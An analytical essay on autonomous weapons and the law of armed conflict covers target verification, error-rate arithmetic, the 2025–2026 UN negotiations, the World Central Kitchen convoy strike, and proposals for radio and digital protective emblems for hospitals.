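| Information gathering | What is there? | The weapon detects radar signals | The weapon searches the area with its camera |
| Reliability assessment | How far can the attacker trust the information? | The weapon compares the signal with its library | The weapon compares the object with features it has learned |
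| Legal characterisation | Does this kind of thing count as a military objective? | People decide before launch | People decide before launch |
| Individuation | Is this particular object the one that the earlier findings describe? | The weapon decides | The weapon decides, then tracks the object until impact |

People also contribute to the first two elements by supplying intelligence and setting the level of confidence that a match must reach.

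The Harpy's task is fairly modest because it detects the hostile radar signal that defines its target category. The camera-guided weapon relies on indirect cues, such as the outline of a hull or barrel. A crane lorry with its boom lowered might share enough of these to be mistaken for a gun. The weapon also has to keep following the same vehicle after choosing it. If two vehicles pass under a bridge and the weapon follows the wrong one on the far side, its earlier checks no longer apply.

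### When verification must be complete

The ICRC believes that only people may make legal judgements, so it wants them to judge every possible strike in advance. An autonomous weapon selects its target without them, so their last chance to judge a strike is when they activate the weapon. The ICRC therefore treats each attack as beginning at activation. It compares activating the weapon to laying a mine, which is when several rules that normally govern attacks begin to apply.

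Sari objects that nobody can verify a target before the weapon has found it. The duty to verify applies to the particular thing the weapon is about to hit, so it continues until the weapon has identified that thing, and the machine must carry out at least the fourth element. International tribunals have also looked at individual targets. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeal judges refused to treat the character of a whole zone as proof that attacks inside it were lawful.

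Anyone who reserves all legal judgement to people must then either conclude, as some scholars do, that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law, or let machines make part of the assessment. The ICRC accepts neither option, and would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

The ICRC's position is easier to defend in an empty area. If a weapon can encounter only enemy warships for the next 20 minutes, judging every possible strike in advance is close to judging the one that happens. In a busy port, the two tasks are very different. This is why the ICRC insists on strict limits on where and when people use these weapons, and against which targets.

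Sari's position is not a free pass for machines either. If people could verify a target more reliably and it was feasible for them to do so, they would have to take part, other things being equal. Nor could they finish the proportionality assessment at launch, because they can't estimate the harm around a target before anyone or anything has found it. Sari sees three ways to deal with this:

- The weapon sends what it has found to a person, who makes the assessment. This slows the attack.
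- The weapon makes the assessment itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that AI lacks the judgement for this.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects. This demands less of the technology but rules out many lawful attacks.

The third option suits an unidentified object near the target as well, since the weapon can treat anything it doesn't recognise as possibly civilian.

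The ICRC and Sari disagree most about whether a weapon that recognises its targets very well may be used in a crowded place. The ICRC would still forbid it, while Sari would allow it if the weapon met the standard the law sets for people and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. Without published error rates for protected people and objects, it would be hard to show that any current weapon meets that standard.

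### A decision rule

Sari argues that a weapon gives effect to the presumption when it holds fire because its confidence in a match is too low. The simplest rule of this kind permits an attack only if

*p* × *w* < *L*,

where *p* is the probability that the object is protected, *w* is the weight given to the harm of hitting it, and *L* is a limit that people set beforehand. Suppose the limit is 1. If hitting a civilian van has a weight of 20, the weapon may attack only when the chance that the object is such a van is below 5%. If the object might instead be a crowded bus, with a weight of 200, the chance has to be below 0.5%.

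One way to set the limit is to compare the expected harm with the expected gain. If *B* is the value of destroying a genuine target, the expected gain is (1 − *p*) × *B*, and the rule becomes

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *w*).

Any threshold therefore implies a rate of exchange between genuine targets and mistakes.

| Highest acceptable chance that the object is protected | Genuine targets whose destruction would offset one mistake |
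|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

The "more likely than not" standard in Norway's manual matches the first row, though the manual doesn't derive it this way. A commander who thinks the rate in that row is far too low has a reason to demand more certainty.

People dispute the weights because there is no common unit for a destroyed rocket launcher and a dead child. A commander whose troops are under fire from the launcher will value its destruction more than a mayor whose residents live beside it would. It is also unclear who should set the weights. If engineers set them during development, they make a political decision without knowing the circumstances of the battle. If a commander can change them on the day, pressure to attack may lead the commander to lower the weight on civilian harm.

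The ICRC objects to the whole approach because it holds that decisions about a person's status are qualitative, depend on context and can't become numerical values in a target profile. Some lawyers add that words such as "doubt" in the protocol refer to a human state of mind. Sari replies that the presumption specifies what must happen when information falls short, not who or what must apply it. He thinks the question should be whether a reasonable commander would accept the level of confidence that people set in the system.

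The formula has a serious flaw if commanders apply it without limits, because a valuable enough target can outweigh almost any doubt. With *w* at 19 and *B* at 1, the highest acceptable chance is 5%. If *B* rises to 19, it becomes 50%, although the evidence about the object hasn't changed. Military advantage would then help decide whether the weapon treats something as a lawful target, although that advantage should count only in the later proportionality test.

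A fixed ceiling on *p* that no military advantage can raise would limit this problem. Sari's more flexible standard could still apply below the ceiling. But even a low ceiling permits many errors if commanders use the weapon often. In 1,000 attacks with a 4% chance of error each, about 40 would hit something protected.

The rule also depends on a realistic value for *p*, which a detector's confidence score may not provide. If the software has no sound basis for estimating *p*, it should treat the object as unknown and hold fire. On a decision-support screen, "unknown" should look different from "checked and found to be military".

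A number also has the advantage of being easier to check than a soldier's private sense of "reasonable certainty". Lawyers can read it before the weapon goes into service, testers can measure how often the weapon exceeds it, and investigators can see afterwards whether anyone changed it. The rule is probably most useful as a minimum condition that can block an attack but doesn't replace the law's other requirements.

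A weapon with enough time could use two thresholds. If *p* is below the lower one, the attack may proceed to the remaining checks. If *p* is between the two, the weapon holds fire while it looks from another angle or asks a person. If *p* is above the higher one, the weapon abandons the attack.

### Army vehicles in civilian traffic

Suppose a weapon searches an area that contains 20 military vehicles and 400 civilian ones. Its detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. It therefore makes 18 correct matches and 8 wrong ones, and the civilian share of all matches is

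8 / (18 + 8) = 31%.

Civilian vehicles outnumber military ones 20 to 1, so the errors add up and only 69% of matches are military. A rule that allowed at most a 5% chance that the target is civilian would block an attack on a typical match, while a rule that required only that the target be "more likely than not" military would allow it.

Suppose that 10 of the 400 civilian vehicles carry protective emblems and that the detector flags them at the same rate as the rest. It will wrongly flag 0.2 of them on average. A perfect emblem veto would therefore reduce the wrong matches from 8 to 7.8, saving one marked vehicle in every five such operations. The civilian share of matches would fall only from 31% to 30%.

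The veto would prevent more mistakes if marked vehicles looked unusually military, as aid convoys often do. If the detector flagged 30% of marked vehicles, it would wrongly match about 3, and the veto would save all 3. Nearly 8 unmarked civilian vehicles would still be among the matches.

A second look might help, depending on whether its errors are unrelated to the first ones. If they are, and the weapon examined all 26 matches again, about 16 military vehicles and 0.16 civilian ones would match twice, so the civilian share would drop to 1%. But if half of the 8 civilian vehicles are lorries that resemble army lorries from every angle, those would match again, and the civilian share would still be about 20%. To recognise those lorries as civilian, the weapon needs a different kind of evidence, such as a person's knowledge that a nearby quarry uses them.

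### Are expected mistakes unlawful?

The ICRC would probably call an attack with the weapon in this example indiscriminate, because eight wrong matches are to be expected. It gives a very similar example, in which someone activates a weapon against troop carriers although civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that critics who reason this way hold autonomous weapons to the wrong standard. The law forbids making civilians the object of attack and using weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective. It doesn't forbid every attack in which the attacker expects civilians to die. If an anti-tank weapon might mistake construction vehicles for tanks, the article says, the commander has to minimise that risk and weigh it against the military advantage. The attack could still be lawful, particularly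 if no other available weapon was more discriminating.

The article's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff and a busy office block next door. It assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers but only three to five civilians, some of them because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the commander would be obliged to choose it.

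On those figures, the drone would save several lives, and a reading of the law that favoured the bomb would be hard to defend on humanitarian grounds. The critics reply that the two kinds of death differ, since the bomb kills the cleaner because she is inside a military objective, whereas the drone selects her and shoots her. The article answers that a drone is not an agent and doesn't attack anyone. On its account, the person who launched the drone directed it at the command centre, and everything afterwards is just a process running.

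That answer works much less well for the vehicle search. The command centre is a specific military objective even if the drone makes mistakes inside it. Twenty army vehicles scattered among 400 others don't make the whole district a military objective, so the eight mistakes can't be treated as incidental to an attack on a larger target. On Sari's reading, the attacker must verify each vehicle, however strong the case for hitting any of the others.

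The command-centre example also compares only two weapons. If the commander could send a drone whose operator approved each shot, the duty to minimise civilian harm might require that instead. The ICRC makes a similar point about any feasible alternative that would let a person intervene.

The article exposes a weakness in blanket claims that autonomous weapons can't distinguish military from civilian. A ship's missile-defence gun can avoid attacking civilians without recognising them if nothing civilian flies like an incoming missile. Whether the weapon can be used lawfully depends on what else in the area could match its target profile.

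### Limits on targets, area and time

Limits on use reduce the number of protected things, listed or not, that a weapon can encounter. The next table applies some of these limits to the vehicle example. It assumes all the army vehicles are in one fifth of the area, while civilian traffic is spread evenly. Five of the army vehicles are tanks, and the detector mistakes only 0.1% of civilian vehicles for tanks because few look like one.

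| Conditions of use | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Civilian share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original search | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| With a perfect emblem veto | 18 | 7.8 | 30% |
| Six hours, with 100 more civilian vehicles arriving each hour | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| Only the fifth of the area that holds the army vehicles | 18 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Only tanks, in the whole area | 4.5 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Only tanks, in that fifth of the area | 4.5 | 0.08 | 2% |

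Either limit reduces the civilian share far more than the emblem veto does, and together they bring it below 5%. But a weapon confined to tanks leaves three quarters of the army vehicles untouched, so someone must attack them by other means or let them go. Planners also need to know roughly where the enemy is before they can draw a smaller area.

The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature also helps, because the legal status of such objects is unlikely to change between launch and impact. By contrast, the ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks used by an army could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

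Limiting a weapon to targets that are "military by nature" is an incomplete safeguard. Some armies build ambulances on the hull of an armoured personnel carrier, so a profile for the carrier may also match the ambulance. A burnt-out tank still looks like a tank, though destroying it again offers no military advantage. A working tank may stand beside a clinic. A weapon with this limit would still need the list, the emblem veto and some estimate of the harm nearby.

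The proposed ban on targeting people would remove the hardest recognition problems. The ICRC points out that countries don't agree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law protects soldiers who clearly express surrender, and that machines can recognise common signs such as raised hands. It adds that the law expects less of a fast jet's pilot than of an infantryman who can see and hear the wounded.

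The article accepts that distance and sensors affect how much care the law demands, so a drone that hovers a few metres from a trench should meet a standard closer to the infantryman's. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for the small, close-range drones that would be most useful against individual soldiers. A ban would not protect people inside a vehicle that the weapon attacks.

Limits on area and time have precedents. Treaty rules on mines require fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban only if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each one detects and engages a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself.

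The ICRC wants similar limits on duration, area and number of strikes, and would allow autonomous weapons only in situations without civilians. These rules would remove much of the value of loitering weapons for armed forces that buy them because they can search for hours. They would affect sailors and air-defence crews less, because their targets often appear where there are few civilians.

### The UN negotiations

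Governments have discussed such limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, but they did not settle whether it would be binding.

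*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. According to Sari, the June 2026 version excluded weapons for which people choose the specific target. That version called for human judgement and control, though not constant direct control, and for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that this phrase could mean that a person must make the legal assessment or only that a person must be accountable for it. The draft therefore left his disagreement with the ICRC unresolved.

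The group held its last two sessions in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. It adopted its final report by consensus on the last day. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records a preparatory meeting at which the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the agreed elements characterise the weapons, confirm that the law of armed conflict applies, require human judgement and control, and cover risk reduction and accountability. The group recommended that the review conference in November endorse the elements and decide how to continue.

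The delegations agreed on less than the consensus suggested. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and wanted each country to choose its own form of human control.

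By August, more than 70 governments, including 66 parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty. Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that negotiations begin.

The conference ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The final wording leaves open whether any new measures will be binding. A diplomat quoted in Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*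 said that a protocol to the convention "remains a possibility".

Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took that route in the 1990s, after judging the convention's restrictions too weak. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the three named opponents of binding rules would probably stay out.

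## Letting protected sites and convoys identify themselves

When a camera can't recognise a hospital or convoy, the people running it may still be able to identify it. The simplest way is humanitarian notification, also called deconfliction, in which aid groups send the warring parties the positions of their buildings and the routes and times of their journeys. Each party's staff should then add the buildings to its no-strike list and warn nearby units about the journeys. Aid workers have the same legal protection whether or not they send a notification, but those who don't are easier to hit by mistake.

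MSF had notified both the American and Afghan authorities about its hospital in Kunduz, but the gunship's crew still didn't know where it was. Notification failed in a similar way for a convoy in Gaza in April 2024, although its organisers had sent far more detail.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On 1 April 2024 the American food charity World Central Kitchen (WCK) moved a shipment of food from a jetty on the Gaza coast to its warehouse in Deir al-Balah. Israeli drones then fired on three WCK cars and killed seven people. The fullest public account is DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), which Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin wrote for the Australian government. He could not compel anyone to give evidence, but he met the Israeli investigators and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound.

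WCK's notification listed the task, the vehicles, the people (with photographs) and the planned route. It went to the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA), an office under Israel's defence ministry, which translated it and passed it to the army's Southern Command. Southern Command's main order dealt mostly with the jetty, and the convoy's movements were in an annex that went out some hours later.

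The Israeli inquiry found that these details never reached the brigade that controlled the strikes or the brigade's drone operator. Binskin did not rule out that somebody had received the annex and not read it. Yoav Har-Even, the retired general who led the inquiry, called the failure to tell the drone team about the route "the biggest mistake", according to JURIST's *Israel dismisses two military officers over World Central Kitchen attack* (2024).

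The brigade therefore had to work out what the convoy was from the video:

1. A local guard on one of the lorries fired into the air. WCK's own security staff never carried weapons, and nobody had told the Israelis to expect armed guards. The brigade's fire-support commander concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy.
2. The brigade asked the CLA about the gunmen. The CLA couldn't reach the convoy, so it contacted WCK's headquarters in the United States, which eventually got a WhatsApp reply from a colleague in Gaza that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges seem to have continued after the strikes.
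3. At the warehouse, the brigade asked for permission to attack the escort vehicles. Higher command refused because they were too close to the aid lorries, and the division commander ordered no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.
4. A drone operator thought he saw a driver put a gun into a WCK car. Har-Even later said it may have been a bag.
5. When the cars drove away, the brigade's staff decided that the order no longer covered them. Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza* reports that the operators considered the humanitarian mission over once the lorries were inside.
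6. The drones hit the three cars in turn over four minutes, while survivors moved from one car to the next. The brigade did not identify the second and third cars afresh before firing, as its procedures required.

The guards had left in another car. A drone followed it north for about three minutes, and the operators saw up to four gunmen get out at a second warehouse. The brigade did not attack them. WCK had put its logo on the roofs of its own cars, but the Israeli inquiry found that the drone operators couldn't see the logos in the dark.

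The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dismissed two officers and reprimanded three. Its *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident* (2024) attributes the incident to mistaken identification, errors in decision-making and a breach of the IDF's own procedures. In August 2026, IDF prosecutors closed the case without a criminal investigation. The IDF's *Criminal Investigation Decisions Regarding 5 Incidents* (2026) lists the armed guards and the cars' departure from the agreed route among the reasons for the mistake.

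The point about the guards is well supported, but the one about the route is much weaker. Binskin found that the brigade had decided to attack before the cars turned south towards Rafah, and Har-Even told him that the investigators discovered the convoy's earlier change of route only later. The brigade had never received the route, so it could hardly have noticed a departure from it.

World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects the army's account and says the IDF knew the team's identities and movements, knew they were unarmed and could see the vehicles clearly. Southern Command did have the team's names and plan, but the people who fired apparently had neither. Whether they could see the markings is still in dispute, and Israel has not agreed to the independent commission that WCK has demanded since 2024.

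### Other notifications that went astray

The IDF announced decisions on four other incidents the same day. Three also involved aid groups whose buildings or journeys the army knew about. The table gives the IDF's account.

| Incident | What the army knew | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MSF convoy, Gaza City, November 2023 | It had coordinated the journey a day earlier | Troops at a checkpoint had not heard of the final approval. The convoy waited, then turned back without permission, and other troops fired warning shots. Two people died, possibly from ricochets |
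| Palestine Red Crescent ambulance, Gaza City, January 2024 | It had coordinated the ambulance's trip to a car in which a child, Hind Rajab, was trapped | A shell allegedly hit the ambulance and killed both paramedics. Military police are investigating failures in the coordination |
| MSF building, Khan Yunis, February 2024 | Its latest information linked the building to MSF | The troops who fired a shell into it lacked that information. They were behind the building, and the sign was on the front. Two people died |

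MSF's *Statement on Israeli Military's decision to deny a criminal investigation* (2026) condemns the closure of both MSF cases, so the IDF's version of them should not be taken as settled. But the army has no obvious reason to invent gaps in its own communications. In each case, some part of the army had information that the soldiers with the weapons lacked, and a more detailed notification from the aid group would have reached the same office and gone no further.

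### Getting the message to the person who fires

Binskin recommended that aid groups have reliable live contact with the CLA, use markers visible by night and day, and share their vehicles' satellite positions with the army. He thought live contact would probably have cleared up the confusion over the guards quickly. That seems right if the brigade had been willing to wait for the answer. By the IDF's account, its staff tried to reach WCK for about half an hour, then attacked without having reached it.

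The army has since set up a joint cell in which the CLA, Southern Command and aid groups plan movements in daily and weekly meetings. The cell does not direct operations, so a drone operator with a question at 11 p.m. would still have to get the answer elsewhere. An easy safeguard to add would be to require the brigade and the drone team to confirm that they have the plan before the convoy gets permission to leave.

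Live positions, unlike a notified route, still work when the driver changes plan. WCK's cars had been due to return to a welcome centre, but went straight towards their accommodation because it was late. Software could treat each car as a moving no-strike entry. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 110 metres in ten seconds and 670 metres in a minute. If its tracker reported once a minute, the software would therefore have to protect a much longer stretch of road around the last known position than if it reported every ten seconds.

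Devitt and colleagues propose a shared network based on the Whiteflag protocol, a standard message format for reporting protected sites and other humanitarian information in a conflict. The messages would go on a blockchain, a record held in many copies that no single party can secretly change. People and weapons could read the same messages, and investigators could later establish what the parties had been told and when. This would make it harder for an army to deny having received a hospital's coordinates, though it would not ensure that a gunner had seen them. Devitt and colleagues leave trials of the network for later work.

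### An emblem for several kinds of sensor

Notification depends on a chain of offices, but a transmitter at a hospital could signal the weapon directly, including weapons that cannot detect a painted cross. The SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own target within a radius of about 150 metres, attacks when two of three features (shape, material and temperature) match. Paint changes none of these, so a red cross on an armoured ambulance would not affect whether the shell attacks it.

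Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, describe a set of signals for such weapons. The law already allows medical units to use lights, radio signals and radar beacons as well as the painted emblem. The German defence ministry funded the work. For a fixed site such as a hospital, the sequence is:

1. A radar transmitter at the hospital constantly sends out its position and a secret code. Radar signals carry roughly 1 to 100 kilometres.
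2. The weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
3. It asks a database whether a protected site is on record at that position and whether the code is genuine.
4. It sends a radio request to a tag at the hospital. This is radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in security passes and warehouse labels. Tags with their own power supply can answer from a few metres to several kilometres away.
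5. When the tag replies, the weapon breaks off and steers clear.

Hinck and colleagues estimate that a missile could have up to 30 seconds' notice. That estimate fits the radar signal, but in this sequence the weapon turns away only after the tag replies, so the tag's range matters more. A missile flying at 250 metres a second that gets the reply at 100 metres has 0.4 seconds to steer clear, which is far too little. At one kilometre it has four seconds, which may be enough. It would make more sense for the missile to turn away at the first credible signal and use any remaining time to check the others.

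Requiring every confirmation also leaves a hospital exposed if one link fails. The next table is based on the assumptions that each of the three confirmations (radar, database and tag) gets through for 90% of real hospitals, that an enemy can fake each one in 10% of attempts, and that the failures and fakes are independent of one another.

| The weapon breaks off after | Real hospitals spared | False hospitals spared |
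|---|---|---|
| All three confirmations | 73% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 97% | 3% |
| Any one | 99.9% | 27% |

Two out of three looks like a good compromise on these numbers. Jamming would undermine it, because an enemy who blocks the radar signal can probably block the database link at the same time. Hinck and colleagues suggest bringing in a person when a signal is missing, but that also needs a radio link.

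Ambulances and medics are harder to include. They move, so the database can't list a fixed position for them. A medic can't carry a radar transmitter, and a long-range signal would reveal a unit's position to the enemy. For medical vehicles, Hinck and colleagues prefer tags that a weapon can read only at short range.

For people on foot, they suggest the far more ambitious step of tagging every handheld weapon in the world and treating anyone without a tag as protected. Every government and arms maker would have to agree to this. Even if they all agreed, a soldier could acquire protection by breaking the tag off his rifle.

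Medics could identify a field hospital without a transmitter by arranging its tents or containers in a large cross of fixed dimensions. Some cruise missiles navigate by using a radar altimeter to compare the ground below with a stored map, and such a missile could recognise the cross and abort the attack. The layout would need no electricity or secret code, but an enemy could copy it with a few dozen tents.

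Hinck and colleagues did not build a prototype, report a trial or estimate the cost, saying only that the effort would be considerable. Hospitals would need transmitters, weapons would need receivers and new software, and armies would have to refit or retire older weapons that could not read the signals. A standard digital certificate may also be too large for a simple unpowered tag, since the certificate takes up one to two kilobytes and the tag holds about one.

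Just Security objects that existing proposals for a new emblem are too technically demanding to be widely adopted. The objection is persuasive for schemes that need both new transmitters and new receivers. A hospital's transmitter gives it no protection until the other side has fitted receivers, and an army has little reason to fit receivers for its enemy's hospitals. The forces most likely to pay for them are probably also the ones that already take the most care. A simpler beacon that existing military receivers could pick up would have a better chance, though weapons would still have to be programmed not to attack its source.

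### The digital emblem

The ICRC leads a separate project, the digital emblem, which is much further along but has a different purpose. It would mark the computer systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations so that military hackers, and the malware they release, can recognise and avoid those systems. The ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) stresses that the mark is not a cybersecurity tool, just as a painted cross is not a shield. The emblem would not stop a hacker who intends to attack a hospital.

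Anyone can copy a picture of a red cross on to a website, so the digital version needs a signature that outsiders can check. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 Modern Warfare Timeless Emblems* lists flags, certificates and metadata labels as the approaches under consideration. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, intends to use the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers consult to turn a web address into a network address. A signed emblem in that directory would work roughly like this:

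1. The hospital creates a pair of linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other one.
2. It writes a short statement that a certain system is protected between certain dates, and signs it with the private key.
3. An authority that others trust, such as a government or the ICRC, signs a second statement confirming that the key belongs to a real hospital.
4. The hospital publishes both statements in DNS, under the address of the system.
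5. A hacker's software looks up the address and finds the statements.
6. It uses the published keys to check both signatures. If anyone has altered even one character, the check fails.
7. It also checks that the dates are valid, that nobody has withdrawn the emblem and that the authority is one its owners accept.

An attacker would not want to look for the emblem if doing so revealed the operation. If the attacker's software had to query the hospital's own computer, a watchful administrator might notice the query and trace it. DNS largely avoids this because computers query it all the time, usually through large shared servers that keep copies of recent answers. The hospital would see a routine request from one of those servers, or nothing if the server already had a copy. The software can then check the signatures on its own machine. The company that runs the shared server could still see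 who sent the query.

Choosing which authority should vouch for a protected site is as much a political problem as a technical one. According to Digital Watch's *Promoting the Digital Emblem* (2023), the computer scientist Felix Linker doubted that the technical bodies that run the naming system could tell a real hospital from a false one, and suggested that governments, international organisations or the ICRC take on the role. A government at war may not believe an endorsement from its enemy. The signatures can't remove that distrust, but they let each side decide which authorities to accept, and a hospital could collect endorsements from more than one.

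Standardisation was still at an early stage in 2026. The IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* says the working group must produce a requirements document, an architecture and a protocol, in that order. The group had hoped to reach the last round of comments on the requirements in November 2025. In July 2026 the IETF still listed the requirements as a working document, and the other two documents were still to come.

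The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is preparing a technical report on the digital emblem, and the ICRC submitted a revised text for it in May, according to the ITU's *1st revised baseline text of XSTR.diem* (2026). The ICRC launched the second phase of the Digital Emblem Project in Geneva on 9 July. The Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026) lists Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and Microsoft among the partners.

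Swissinfo reports that testing and refining the prototype will take several years, and that governments will also have to write the emblem into the law of armed conflict. They made a similar change in the 1970s, when they updated the rules so that forces could identify medical aircraft at night.

So far the ICRC's project covers only computer systems and data. The technical standard may end up broader, since IETF's *DIEM Architectural Considerations* (2026) refers to "physical or virtual assets" and mentions uses unrelated to war, such as trade labels. In principle a building or a lorry could have a signed emblem. But a missile could not find a hospital's emblem through DNS unless it already had the hospital's web address, because DNS has no entries for map positions. Somebody would have to link emblems to coordinates, or broadcast them by radio as Hinck and colleagues propose. The signatures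 would carry over to such a system fairly easily, but it would still need receivers and a duty to obey the emblems.

### False use of the mark

An enemy headquarters could protect itself by faking a signal that stops weapons automatically. Hinck and colleagues accept that this would be more tempting than misusing a painted cross, because a successful fake could disable an attack in progress. Even if the weapon only paused to consult a person, the defenders would gain time to shoot it down. Fake signals would also be harder to expose, because a journalist can photograph a red cross on an ammunition store but not a radar signal, and operators might never learn that their drone had turned away.

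Armed groups already misuse visible marks, if the Israeli army is right about a strike in August 2025. AFP's *Israel says it struck Gazan militants posing as aid workers* (2025) reports the army's claim that it killed five militants who were standing beside a car with World Central Kitchen's logo and had no connection with the charity. Liebermann, in *Armed group posing as aid workers targeted in Israeli strike*, writes that several of the men in the army's video appear to be armed. An operator might conclude that a logo proves nothing, but the next car with that logo could be genuine.

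Signed emblems would help because the impostors could not produce WCK's signature just by painting its logo. An authority can also withdraw an emblem from someone who abuses it. Digital Watch's *Law, Tech, Humanity, and Trust* describes public monitoring of new certificates, which lets outsiders spot any that should never have been issued. The position check makes it harder to record a hospital's radio signal and replay it from a barracks.

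These identification methods don't show what is happening inside a building. A signature proves only that an authority once accepted the place as a hospital, so fighters who move into the basement benefit from a genuine emblem. A tag from a real ambulance would also still work on an army lorry. Inspections could catch some of these cases. A weapon should also log every attack it breaks off and send the log when it next has a connection, so that its owners can look for emblems in unlikely places.

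Hinck and colleagues mention the harsher remedy of revoking all the emblems of a side that cheats. That might deter commanders, but it would also hide every real hospital on that side from the weapons that rely on the signal, even though the patients would still be legally protected. Just Security's answer to misuse is that one side's crimes don't release the other from its duty to distinguish. So a false emblem can justify a closer look at that site, but not ignoring emblems in general.

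### Using the signal to find victims

Every method described so far relies on the attacker wanting to spare hospitals. An attacker who wants to destroy them could use the same information as a target list, and many Syrian doctors came to believe that their hospitals were being targeted this way.

During the Syrian war, hospitals gave their coordinates to the UN, which passed them to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition. Attacks on hospitals continued, including on some that had shared their coordinates. One was the surgical hospital at al-Atareb, near Aleppo, according to Hinck and colleagues. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times investigations as evidence that Russia and Syria attacked protected medical facilities intentionally.

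In 2019 the UN Secretary-General set up a board of inquiry into attacks in north-western Syria on sites that were on the list or had UN support. The UN published a summary of its findings in April 2020. The board thought it highly probable that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out several of the attacks, including some on health facilities.

The inquiry did not say which ally it meant or name Russia. Its members could not visit the sites because Syria did not let them in. It was an internal inquiry, not a court, so it made no findings of legal responsibility. It also did not establish that anyone had used the UN's coordinates to choose or find a target.

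Even with good data, it is difficult to tell whether notification guides attackers to hospitals. Suppose bombs hit 20 of 100 listed hospitals and 10 of 100 unlisted ones. The list might have doubled the risk, or the hospitals nearest the front might have been the most anxious to register. A deliberate attacker may also have already known where the hospitals were, from informers or from following ambulances. The board's findings therefore support the conclusion that notification did not stop forces that were willing to hit hospitals, but not that it guided them.

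Whether a hospital director should send the building's coordinates depends on who is attacking and how well hidden the building is. A large hospital with a sign on the road reveals almost nothing by sending them, and might avoid a mistake like the one in Kunduz. A clinic in a cellar or a cave takes a much greater risk. Notification also helps even against a hostile force, because a commander who received the coordinates can't plausibly claim afterwards not to have known.

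The designers of the digital emblem reply that it carries the same risks as a painted one, and that a hospital can take it down when exposure becomes dangerous. Taking it down hides the hospital's details only from attackers who haven't already copied them. The two safeguards also conflict somewhat, because a public register of certificates that exposes impostors also lists the genuine hospitals.

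A partial solution would be for an army to submit a proposed aimpoint to a neutral body and learn only whether it was too close to a protected site, without receiving the list. Cryptographic methods could keep the aimpoint secret from the neutral body. A hostile force could still reconstruct the list by asking about every part of a city. Covering 100 square kilometres at intervals of 100 metres takes about 10,000 questions, so a limit of 50 a day would stretch the search to 200 days. But that limit would be too low for a force that planned to hit 1,000 targets on the first day of a war and wanted to check them all.

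## Testing the restriction and supervising it in use

A restriction works if it rarely overlooks a protected person, place or object in the conditions where soldiers use it. Testers can estimate the failure rate before a weapon enters service, but that estimate goes out of date, so someone also has to look for failures afterwards.

### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to review each new weapon they develop or buy to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. It doesn't specify how to test the weapon or require governments to publish the review's findings. American policy separately requires similar reviews. A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon needs to know how it behaves around civilians, so a review without good test data is of little use.

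The main American policy on testing such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. They must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", and that the weapon breaks off or consults its operator if it can't finish an attack within the intended time and area. Before the weapon enters service, someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, the way people use it, and its data inputs, which presumably include the stored no-strike list.

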